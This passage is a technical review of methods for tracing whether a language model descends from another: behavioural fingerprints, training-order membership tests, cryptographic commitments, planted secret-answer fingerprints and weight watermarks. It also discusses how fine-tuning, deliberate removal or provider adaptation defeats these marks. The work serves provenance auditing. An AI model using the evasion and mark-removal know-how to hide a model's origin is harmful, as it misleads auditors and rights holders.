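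The comparison is somewhat unfair to Model Provenance Testing, because Zhang and colleagues scored it by the raw share of matching tokens, without comparing the suspect against control models. A change of format lowers a suspect's agreement with the controls as well as with the source, so the full method might have performed better.

Stemma's error rate is also less certain than it appears in the table. The main benchmark had 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1% false positive rate means at most six errors. The researchers also used those same pairs to set the threshold. The pairs came from only seven groups, three of them built on Qwen models.

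Stemma also assumes that the provider does not adapt to the test. The provider may know how the method works, but it must not know which questions the tester will ask or alter its replies to them. This assumption is reasonable when the provider does not know that anyone is checking, but much less so once an accusation is public, especially because the questions come from a well-known exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions, and they warn against relying on a Stemma score alone to attribute a model or enforce a licence.

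### Fingerprints from one-word answers

A much cheaper fingerprint relies on models being bad at choosing randomly. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner sent 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ten such requests in four languages, asking for numbers, colours, animals and the like. The survey cost $34.44. To compare two models, he measured how much the distributions of their answers to each request differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and averaged the results.

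The nearest other model belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. This result is informative but falls well short of proving descent, because two models in one of Bruckner's families, such as GPT or Claude, don't necessarily share any weights.

Further training can also hide a model's origin from this test. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from a Llama model, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. A tester who relied on these answers would have wrongly concluded that the model descended from Qwen.

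Bruckner also studied a different question, whether a service is running the model it advertises. He split each model's answers into two halves and compared them with each other and with halves from other models. The equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, 7.3% of comparisons within one model failed to match and 7.3% of comparisons between different models matched.

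It would probably be higher for descent, because a fine-tune differs from its parent more than a model differs from itself. The two goals also conflict. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a good fingerprint should survive fine-tuning, whereas a check on an advertised model should detect it.

### What else changes a model's replies

The same weights can give different replies depending on how a company runs them. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. The typical distance between their answers was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. In ten of the pairs, the providers' answers differed more than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Rounded weights or an update at one provider could explain such gaps, and Bruckner does not treat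 them as evidence of fraud.

Depending on its sampling settings, a service may return the most likely token every time or draw at random from several likely ones. Model Provenance Testing compares the most likely tokens, so if the service draws at random, the tester has to repeat each prompt and take the most common reply.

A company can also change a model's behaviour with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's message. This is one reason a model's answer about what it is can be unreliable. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a system prompt could make any of the models tested claim another identity.

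Some services divide their traffic among several models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses "substitution" for replacing the expected model on every request and "dilution" for replacing it on only some. Dilution can greatly increase the number of prompts a test needs. Suppose a descendant agrees with the source seven percentage points more often than the best control does, but handles only a quarter of requests. If the service's other model agrees with the source as often as the best control does, the measured lead shrinks to 1.75 points. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so the tester would need about 16,000 prompts instead of 1,000 for an equally strong result.

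### The effect of earlier conversation

The tests described so far mostly treat each prompt as the start of a new conversation, but Tian examined replies later in a conversation. Language models process the whole conversation before each reply, so the earlier text influences how they write.

When one model continued a conversation that another had begun, it picked up some of the other's style. A classifier that saw only the new replies identified which of ten models had written the earlier turns 30% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The effect remained six turns later. An unrelated model could therefore resemble the source because a user had pasted the source's text into the conversation.

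A long conversation can also change a model's fingerprint. Tian collected reference answers in new conversations, set a threshold that 5% of them would fail, and then put the same random-choice questions to the same models in the middle of long conversations. The threshold wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of sessions and Google's Gemma-3-27B in all of them. When asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. A standard test of whether two sets of replies come from the same model did even worse, wrongly rejecting each of the nine models in at least 55% of trials.

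In Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, the tester sends the entire conversation to the developer's official service four times at each turn, then ranks the suspect's reply among those four by how typical it is of the claimed model. If the suspect is that model, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. It would come last one time in five, so a last place on a single turn is weak evidence against it, but the chance of coming last on four turns in a row is 1 in 625. LINEUP uses Fisher's method to combine the ranks from all the turns.

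In trials on two commercial models, LINEUP flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and detected 81% of those in which another model had taken over. Testing four turns required 16 reference replies, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The references have to be recent. When Tian collected them two to four days late in an earlier run, the test flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions.

LINEUP checks whether a service runs a particular model, so a fine-tuned descendant should fail it. But tests of descent should follow the same principle and give the source, the suspect and the controls the same conversation at about the same time. That is difficult with a finished product like Cursor's, because a tester who cannot see its built-in instructions cannot give them to the control models.

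### When most flags are wrong

Even a test with a low error rate can produce mostly false accusations if descendants are rare. The share of flags that are correct is

bw / (bw + (1 − b)f)

where *b* is the base rate, *w* the power and *f* the false positive rate.

Suppose a tester screens 10,000 services, 100 of which run a descendant of the source. If both error rates are 7.3%, the test will flag 93 of the descendants and wrongly flag 723 of the other 9,900 services, so only 11% of the flags will be correct.

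| False positive rate | Power | Descendants flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 92.7% | 93 | 723 | 11% |
| 1% (Stemma's main result) | 87.8% | 88 | 99 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 92.7% | 93 | 10 | 90% |

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than raising the power. At a false positive rate of 7.3%, even a test with perfect power would be right about only 12% of the models it flags.

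The base rate is much higher when there is already reason for suspicion. If other evidence, such as a matching tokenizer, had put the chance of descent at 50%, a flag from the 7.3% test would be right 93% of the time. The same result can therefore be quite strong evidence in a dispute like the one over Composer 2, even though it can be nearly worthless in a broad search.

Nobody can yet show that a black-box test based on control models has a false positive rate of 0.1%. By the rule illustrated in Ortiz-García and colleagues' survey, a tester would need to test about 3,000 independent, unrelated models without a false match. The largest collection described above has 531 models, most of them derived from the same 57. Li and colleagues found one false match in 2,400 mismatched pairs, a rate of about 0.04%, but those pairs reuse the same 160 descendants and 16 base models, so they contain far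 fewer than 2,400 independent comparisons.

### Screening, then confirming

An inexpensive test with a 7.3% false positive rate can still be useful if a flag leads to a second test instead of an accusation. In the example, the first test cuts 10,000 services to 816 and misses only seven of the 100 descendants. Suppose the second test has 90% power and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would confirm about 83 of the 93 remaining descendants and wrongly confirm about one of the 723 unrelated models, so nearly 99% of the final matches would be correct.

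This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the first test flagged an unrelated model because it had the same training data as the source, another test of the model's replies could easily make the same mistake. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, ideally the weights. Li and colleagues similarly compare weights to determine which of two models is the parent, but assume that an earlier step, such as Model Provenance Testing, has already shown the models to be related.

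The two stages also need different thresholds. Screening should miss few descendants, because the second test is run only on the models that screening flags. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with that priority. As long as some candidate is significantly closer to the suspect than the rest, the method moves the closest one to a shortlist. When a suspect had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the shortlist contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

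Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee about missed ancestors, but it does not cover unrelated models on the shortlist. Their test assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally close to the suspect, which the GPT-2 models show is often untrue. A candidate trained on similar data could therefore be shortlisted without being an ancestor. That is acceptable if an expert will check the shortlist, as Qiu and colleagues intend.

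In a broad search, the tester should spread the screening across many providers, since descendants may cluster as the transgenes did in Oaxaca. Confirming that a flagged service runs a descendant is harder, because the provider holds the weights. The provider could let an independent auditor confidentially compare them with the source model's. If it refuses, and the developer planted a secret answer in the source model before release, the tester can check whether the service gives that answer.

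## Training order as evidence of descent

Tests that compare a suspect with control models have uncertain error rates, because unrelated models may have trained on similar data. The source model's developer may have a record of the order in which it trained the model on its data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, which Rohith Kuditipudi, Jing Huang, Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes how to use that order to test for descent with an exact false positive rate.

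Developers usually shuffle their training data at random. The trained model gives slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in training than to earlier ones, because later training partly overwrites the effects of earlier training. If a suspect model also gives higher probabilities to the passages that came late in the source model's training, it almost certainly has some connection with that training run, since the shuffle had no influence on unconnected models.

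*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) shows how a model's memory of one passage fades as training continues. When Potts's co-author Huang inserted the passage into the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the model's loss on it fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then gradually rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. Early research on Pythia, another family of openly documented models, had found no effect of training order. Potts thinks this research missed the effect because it counted only passages that a model could recite word for word.

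### From a shuffle to a p-value

The tester measures the log-likelihood of many training passages under the suspect, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the suspect gives each passage. Some passages are easier to predict than others for any model, so the tester subtracts the log-likelihood under a reference model that has no connection with the source's training run. The test statistic is

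φ = ρ(log p<sub>suspect</sub>(xᵢ) − log p<sub>reference</sub>(xᵢ), tᵢ)

where xᵢ is a passage, tᵢ is its position in the training order, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which the Stanford tests on weights also use. Here is an invented example with five passages:

| Position in training | Suspect | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.10 | −3.11 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.40 | −2.43 | 0.03 |
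| 3 | −3.60 | −3.62 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2.90 | −2.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −3.30 | −3.36 | 0.06 |

The suspect's own numbers do not follow the training order, and their correlation with it is −0.3. The differences rise in that order except that the second and third passages are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

If the suspect has no connection with the source's training run, the shuffle was equally likely to put these passages in any of 120 orders. Five of those orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more: the perfect match and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04.

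This reasoning holds whatever the passages contain. An unrelated model may have trained on all of them, or may be unusually good at predicting medical text, but neither can raise the false positive rate because the passages were shuffled at random. If a developer instead chose the order deliberately, such as by putting easy texts first and hard ones last, unrelated models might well show a correlation too. Many developers train in phases with different data, so the tester should use the order within a single shuffled phase.

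Real correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 would have a p-value of about 0.16 with 10,000 passages, 0.0008 with 100,000 and 10⁻²³ with a million.

### Forty-one descendants

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. They used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo. The paper's abstract gives p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, but the detailed results include seven higher ones:

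| Descendant | Base model | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| LinguaCustodia's finance model | Pythia 1.4B | 0.59 |
| kykim0's Tulu fine-tune | Pythia 1.4B | 0.30 |
| Lambda Labs' instruction fine-tune | Pythia 1.4B | 0.027 |
| naxautify's "8k" version | Pythia 1.4B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| OLMo 0724 Instruct | OLMo 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| OLMo 0724 SFT | OLMo 7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Neelectric's fine-tune of OLMo 2 Instruct | OLMo 2 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

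At a threshold of 0.001, the test detected 38 of the 41 descendants, a power of 93%. Only the first three results are misses. The other four are strong evidence of descent, and using more passages should make them stronger.

The two OLMo 0724 models were harder to link because the order of the second pass through their data was not available. The team had to use the order of the first pass, whose effect later training had partly overwritten.

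The three misses were small models, which memorize less. Fine-tuning had also raised their loss on Pythia's training data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so the typical probability they gave the correct token had dropped from about 5% to roughly 1% or less. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models escaped detection only by becoming much worse. They may still have been useful, however, because a finance model can predict general text badly and still be good at finance.

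Ordinary further training weakened the signal much less. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model taken at step 70,000 and tested after another 70,000 steps of training still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶.

The test also seems to have exposed a labelling error. EleutherAI trained one set of Pythia models on a dataset called the Pile and another on a copy with duplicate texts removed. A widely used 2.8-billion-weight model, supposedly trained on the deduplicated copy, had a p-value of 0.91 for that copy's training order and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the original Pile's.

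### The same data in another order

Pythia's two sets of models provide a demanding check because they were trained on nearly the same data. The 12-billion-parameter model from the first set had a p-value of 0.95 for the second set's training order. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the second set's data in a different order had a p-value of 0.54.

Comparing models' replies gave the wrong result on a similar pair. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran Nikolić and colleagues' test, with prompts from the Pile, on the separately trained 1.4-billion-weight models from the two sets. The two models agreed on 80% of tokens, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tune on only 77%. The test would have classified the unrelated pair as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

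A match in training order does not prove that anyone copied weights. Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order, so the test cannot show which size a suspect came from. Anyone who trained a new network on Pythia's published data in its published order would probably test positive too. Researchers do reuse published orders. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last training stage of OLMo 2 1B in its developer's original order, changing only a few documents. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the order private until a dispute arises.

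Distillation normally leaves too faint a trace for the test to detect. In pilot experiments that Potts describes, the team found a signal only when the student had trained on an enormous number of the teacher's outputs, possibly as much text as the teacher itself was trained on. The test would therefore not help OpenAI with its distillation accusation against Moonshot, and neither would a comparison of weights.

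Other tests address distillation directly. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that the true teacher stood out from the other candidates for all 19 students tested, with p-values of 10⁻⁷⁰ or less. The null hypothesis is that each of four candidates comes closest to the student a quarter of the time, so these p-values, like those of Model Provenance Testing, do not give the rate of false accusations.

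### Reference models, queries and learning rates

The choice of reference model greatly affects the test's power. For the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model trained on the deduplicated data, 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference and 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference. Using the Pythia model of the same size trained on the data before deduplication gave 8 × 10⁻²⁰, and even a 410-million-weight model trained on that data gave about 10⁻⁶. A developer could therefore prepare for disputes fairly cheaply by training a small model on the same data in a different order.

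The tester also needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are usually enough for a p-value below 0.001, which would have cost about $180 on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini at May 2025 prices.

Services that hide token probabilities are harder to test, but a tester can send the beginning of a training passage and check whether the next token in the reply matches the original. One reply gives only a crude estimate of that token's probability, but the errors average out over many passages. With three million passages from OLMo 7B's training data, one reply per passage gave a p-value of 0.0002, four gave 6 × 10⁻⁷, and sixteen did no better than four. This experiment used a base model, and the estimates would be much less useful for a chat model that answers the passage instead of continuing it.

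The strength of the signal also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In OLMo 2's last stage, the learning rate falls steadily to zero. Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of documents at known points in that stage and compared them with similar documents they had left out. Early documents raised the log-likelihood by 0.084 per token at first, but only 21% of that gain remained at the end. Late documents raised it by 0.022, of which 82% remained, so both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018 per token.

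Banaei and colleagues did not run the training-order test, but their result suggests that it would have little power if the tester used the order from such a stage. This low power would not cause false accusations. Kuditipudi and colleagues used the order from OLMo 2's much longer first stage, where the signal was clear. Banaei and colleagues also found that 89% of the average effect survived the full process of turning their model into an assistant, which is encouraging for tests of chat models.

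### When only the suspect's text is available

Sometimes a tester cannot query the suspect model and has only text that it may have written, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches to this problem.

The first relies on models repeating phrases from their training data, especially recent phrases. The tester divides the training data into batches, counts how many phrases of up to eight tokens each batch shares with the suspect's text, and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. These are the median p-values for a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model:

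| Tokens of suspect text | Unmodified source | After 10% more training |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 |
| 6.4 million | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 19.2 million | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

The abstract puts the requirement at several hundred thousand tokens, but these figures suggest that testing even an unmodified copy takes more than a million, or about ten novels' worth. That rules out testing one person's posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using the method to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a particular model.

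The second approach needs far less text but much more computation. The developer returns to a late training checkpoint and repeats the rest of training several times, reshuffling the remaining data each time. If the suspect's text came from the released model, it should be more likely under that model than under the retrained copies. The score is the text's log-likelihood under the released model minus its average under the copies, divided by the copies' standard deviation.

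In experiments with 3-million-weight models that wrote children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. But the method lost its power after the suspect model received further training equal to 1% of the original run, even when tested on 32,000 tokens of text.

A larger experiment used three existing versions of OLMo 2 7B whose last training stages used the same data in different orders. One served as the source and the other two as retrained copies. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, though a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

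Those p-values are too low because they treat the standard deviation of two copies' scores as exact. A t-test that allowed for the uncertainty would give about 0.12 instead of 0.0014. Ranking the released model against the copies would give an exact p-value, but with two copies it could not fall below 1/3. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 copies. If each copy repeated 1% of the original training, together they would use about ten times as much compute as the original run. The evidence that a few hundred tokens are enough therefore comes mainly from the tiny story-writing models.

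### Proving that the order came first

A developer that tests a suspect model privately can trust its own record of the training order, but a court or an auditor cannot, because an accuser could fabricate the record after the test. The accuser could sort the passages by the suspect model's scores, call that the training order, and report a perfect correlation.

A cryptographic commitment prevents this. A hash function converts a file into a short code called a digest, and with modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. When releasing the model, the developer combines its training record with a long random number and publishes the digest of the result. The digest reveals nothing useful about the record. In a dispute, the developer discloses the record and the number, and anyone can recompute the digest to confirm that neither has changed. *Utility-Aware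 Data Pricing* (2026) describes such a scheme using SHA-256, a standard hash function.

If the developer doesn't want to disclose its whole training record, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only some documents, such as those from Wikipedia. A Merkle tree makes this possible by hashing each entry and then combining the digests in pairs until one remains. The developer publishes this final digest, and can later prove that an entry belongs to a record of a billion entries by disclosing the entry and about 30 digests. As with the texts for REEF, both sides should agree on the documents before seeing the suspect's scores.

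A commitment fixes the order but does not show that it was random. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes deriving the order from the data. The developer hashes every document, hashes the results together with a number of its choice, and uses the final digest to seed a public random number generator, which shuffles the data. Changing a single character in any document produces a completely different order.

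A dishonest developer could still try many numbers and keep the order that best fitted a rival's existing model, then accuse that model's later versions. The best of a billion attempts would typically have a p-value of about 10⁻⁹ by luck. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ would therefore not be convincing if the developer could have searched this way, but one of 10⁻²⁰ would be.

An auditor also needs to know that the developer trained on the data in the declared order. Choi and colleagues found that a model's memorization of each section of its data is usually strongest at the first checkpoint after training on that section. An auditor with the checkpoints can look for that pattern using 1% of the data and about 1.3% of the original training compute.

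*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more thorough method that keeps a signed record during training. Each entry commits to a batch of data and to the weights before and after the model trained on it, and depends on the previous entry, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. A verifier can check the record by repeating a few randomly chosen training steps. Keeping the record slowed the training of a 2-billion-weight model by at most 19%.

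All these methods require the developer to keep exact copies of its data, because even a tiny change to a text gives it a different digest. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses this drawback. A developer that has already released a model can still publish a commitment to its training order, but the commitment will be useful mainly against suspects that appear later.

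## Marks planted before release: secret answers and watermarks

Besides recording the training order, a developer can plant evidence of descent in a model before releasing it. The evidence can be secret answers to secret questions (a planted fingerprint) or a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words (a watermark). A developer who plants a mark does not have to rely on an accidental one, such as ModelBest's unpublished scans of bamboo slips.

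A planted mark also helps show whether a suspect model was derived from the source, or the source from it, and whether the two only share an older ancestor. Similarity scores leave both questions open. Because the developer adds the mark just before release, a suspect model that carries it probably came from that release. A model that only shares an older ancestor with the source will lack the mark. For example, if ModelBest had planted a mark in MiniCPM, a model that someone else built from Llama 3 would not have had it.

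### Answers fixed by a hash

In the simplest scheme, a developer writes ten unusual questions, chooses an answer to each and fine-tunes the model to give those answers. The developer can then recognize a copy, but may not convince anyone else, because a dishonest accuser could ask a rival's model ten questions, write down the replies and claim to have planted them.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, prevent this by letting a hash function choose the answers. The owner picks ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner hashes that question together with all ten questions and the whole list. The last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, selects an answer from the list. Anyone who has the questions and the list can repeat the calculation.

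An accuser who has already seen a model's replies cannot declare them to be the secret answers, because the hash will nearly always select different ones. Rewording one question to make its answer match the model's reply would also change the other nine answers. Matching all ten by trial and error would take about 10²⁴ attempts.

The owner then trains the model until it gives each selected answer with at least 90% probability. The training examples put the questions after many different system prompts, because a company's own instructions can otherwise change the reply. With this training, questions made of random tokens produced the right answer more than 99% of the time under all seven instructions tested, while questions in ordinary English averaged 83%.

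### Matches by luck

Russinovich and colleagues accept two right answers out of ten as proof. An unrelated model has at most about one chance in 256 of matching each answer. That is true even of a model that begins every reply with "Sure", because the hash is equally likely to select any other answer on the list. The probability of two or more matches is therefore

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.0007

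or about seven in 10,000. Russinovich and colleagues give a lower estimate, 4.5 in 100,000, because the unmarked models they tested gave the required answer less than once in 1,000 tries. The higher figure is safer to use in a dispute, since it depends on the hash and not on the habits of a few models.

A threshold of two is too low if the accuser could have chosen the questions after seeing the suspect model. About one set of questions in 1,500 would pass by luck, so an accuser could keep trying sets until one passed. Only matching all ten answers would take 10²⁴ attempts. Publishing a digest of the questions before release, as a developer can do with its training order, would prevent this. Raising the threshold to six would also help. An accuser who tried a billion sets would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one that passed, while a model that gave each answer 90% of the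 time would still pass 99.8% of the time.

Asking the questions repeatedly also makes chance matches more likely. After further training on medical conversations, one marked Llama 3 model needed up to 25 rounds of questions to have a 99% chance of giving two right answers. An unrelated model whose replies vary from round to round also gets 25 chances at each question. At the researchers' rate of 1 chance match per 1,000 tries, it would match two or more answers about 2.4% of the time, compared with 0.0045% in a single round. A tester who plans to repeat the questions should raise the threshold beforehand.

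Later schemes must also deal with invented matches. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses 192 ordinary questions that each have two acceptable answers. The owner changes the model's answers to about half of them so that the full set encodes a name. The encoding has enough redundancy to recover the name when up to eight of the code's 24 characters are wrong. But a secret key determines which answers stand for 0 and which for 1, so a claimant who chose the key afterwards could make any model appear to contain any name. The scheme therefore requires the owner to register a digest of the name and key with a trusted timestamping service before release.

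A valid mark shows only who marked a copy, not who trained the model. Somebody could download an open model, plant their own questions in it and claim to have made it. Russinovich and colleagues propose settling such disputes by checking the earliest public versions. If the original developer's mark also appears in the claimant's first release, the developer's model came first. This works only if someone has kept dated copies of both releases.

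### Why an owner needs many questions

To prove a claim in public, the owner has to disclose the questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that owners should assume a question is useless after one test, because other companies running copies could then block it. Chain & Hash uses up ten questions at a time, because checking any one answer requires seeing the whole set. An owner therefore needs several sets, or an examiner whom both sides trust to keep the questions confidential.

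Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 questions in Llama 3.1-8B with little loss of ability. To limit the loss, they chose answers that were uncommon but sensible, because training a model to give random answers to ordinary questions distorts it more. For each question, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, set aside the most likely ones, which held about 80% of the total probability, and picked the answer from the next three.

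However, unrelated models can match such answers more often. The researchers' formula allows for up to a one-in-three chance of a match per question. With 1,024 questions, a tester who wants a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would need at least 401 matches. The full set of questions would then be enough for 24 tests. If a copy still gave every answer correctly, eight questions would be enough for each test.

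An owner with many questions can also plant different ones in each licensee's copy, so that the owner can tell whose copy leaked. Marking each copy separately can be slow. Russinovich and colleagues needed eight minutes to ten hours per model on eight graphics processors.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, trained a second network that converts a written description of a question and answer into a small set of weight changes, so planting a new mark needs no further training. On each of 15 models, at least 96% of 300 new marks worked, and at least 94% still worked after the weights were rounded to eight bits. Most also survived further fine-tuning.

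These success rates are not comparable with those of other methods, because a mark counted as working if it moved the model's reply significantly closer to the intended answer, even if the reply did not match it. The researchers did not compare their method with earlier planted fingerprints. They considered such a comparison unfair because those methods train separately for every mark. Marks that differ by recipient also do not help when everyone downloads the same public file.

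### How a watermark works

A watermark is present in ordinary replies, so the tester does not need secret questions. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known design in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the green ones slightly more likely. The division depends on a secret key and the preceding text, so a token may be green in one place and red in another.

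Someone who has the key can recompute every division and count the green tokens in a text. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, about a quarter of the tokens in unmarked text will be green. The detection score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose that a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 300 are green. The expected number is 250, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 13.7. The score is 50/13.7, or about 3.65. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 7,700 times.

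The same 30% share would give a score of 1.15 in a text of 100 tokens and 11.5 in a text of 10,000. Extra text helps only if it is new, because a repeated phrase has the same colours each time. Detectors therefore usually count each repeated sequence once.

As in the training-order test, the randomness protects unrelated models, which have no reason to prefer tokens that a secret key has coloured green.

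### Moving the watermark into the weights

Companies that keep their models on their own servers usually add the watermark in the software that selects each token, so the weights contain no trace of it. As *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out, someone who downloads the weights also chooses the software that runs them, and can leave out the watermarking step. An open model therefore has to produce watermarked text through its weights alone.

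One way to build a watermark into a model's weights is to train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead alters the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. To test a text, the developer calculates how much more probable it is under the marked model than under the original. At a false positive rate of 1%, this test identified at least 99% of 200-token passages from a marked Llama 2 model.

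That false positive rate may not apply to other AI models, because the unmarked passages in the test came from web pages. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual score for unmarked text depends on its source, so their method gives no p-value. Before using it to accuse a company, a developer would have to measure how unrelated models score. The developer must also keep the original last layer private, which rules out the method for any model whose unmarked weights are already public.

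Watermarks in weights generally survive quantization but weaken with fine-tuning. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, they could still detect the watermark in all of its news-style passages but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop, from about 98% of passages detected before fine-tuning to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects.

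Those rates are too low to identify the author of a single passage but may be high enough to trace a model, because the tester can collect many replies. If each passage from an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching by chance, 100 independent passages should produce about one false match. Finding 20 matches would be overwhelming evidence of the watermark.

Developers can also train a watermark to last longer. Scharff and colleagues repeatedly simulated merging during training, which made the watermark easier to detect in merged models than one from standard training. *OpenMarkX* trains the watermark to withstand small changes to the weights. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with at most 48% and 23% for earlier methods.

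A watermark is weaker evidence of copied weights than a secret answer. Training on watermarked text can teach a model the watermark, so a model distilled from the source model might have the watermark without any copied weights. A distilled model would be much less likely to learn a secret answer, because its training data would have to include the secret question.

### A watermark only in French

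Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. They train a model to watermark its replies to French prompts and to answer other prompts as before. The tester asks ordinary questions in French, joins the replies and calculates one detection score.

They used 1,000 questions with replies of up to 200 tokens each, or up to 200,000 tokens in total, which they estimate would cost about $0.20. If the test counted every token, a green share of only about 25.3% would be enough to detect the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The method can therefore detect a watermark that fine-tuning has made very faint.

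Gloaguen and colleagues compared it with two earlier planted fingerprints on three chat models of 1 to 8 billion weights. One was Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains a model to give the same odd reply to eight strange questions. The other was Nasery and colleagues' method, with 1,024 questions. The table averages the share of tests in which each method found its mark:

| Change to the marked model | Instructional Fingerprinting | Nasery and colleagues | French watermark |
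|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned (six versions of each model) | 17% | 6% | 100% |

The French watermark also survived fine-tuning on French conversations, which one might expect to overwrite it. The comparison did not include Chain & Hash.

Results for the older methods depend heavily on the model and the implementation. When Hong and colleagues tested Nasery and colleagues' method, a marked Llama 3 model still gave 81–84% of its secret answers after fine-tuning, down from 88%. A marked Qwen3 model gave only about 10% even before any changes. Developers should test a mark on their own model before relying on it.

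The French watermark made the models' French worse. The three models' average scores for French replies, graded from 0 to 10 by another AI model, fell from 5.1, 6.5 and 6.9 to 3.2, 5.1 and 4.8. Scores on a French benchmark fell by only one to three percentage points. A weaker watermark would do less damage but require more questions to detect. A watermark in mathematics also takes more questions to detect than one in French, because mathematical answers leave less freedom in choosing words.

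*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes marking the structure of a model's conclusions on chosen subjects instead of its choice of words. It reports finding the mark in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, with no false positives among the unmarked models.

### What a missing mark shows

A missing mark is stronger evidence against descent when the mark survives in more of the true descendants. Suppose other evidence puts the chance of descent at 50%. If the mark survives in 90% of descendants and unrelated models almost never match it, failing to find it lowers the chance to about 9%. If it survives in only 17%, as with Instructional Fingerprinting after fine-tuning, the chance falls only to about 45%.

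The tester can estimate the mark's survival rate by putting the marked source model through changes like those the suspect probably had, then running the same test. But the estimate may be wrong if the suspect's maker tried to remove the mark. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that planted marks often fail against deliberate removal. A missing mark is therefore weak grounds for clearing a company that had a reason to hide its model's origin.

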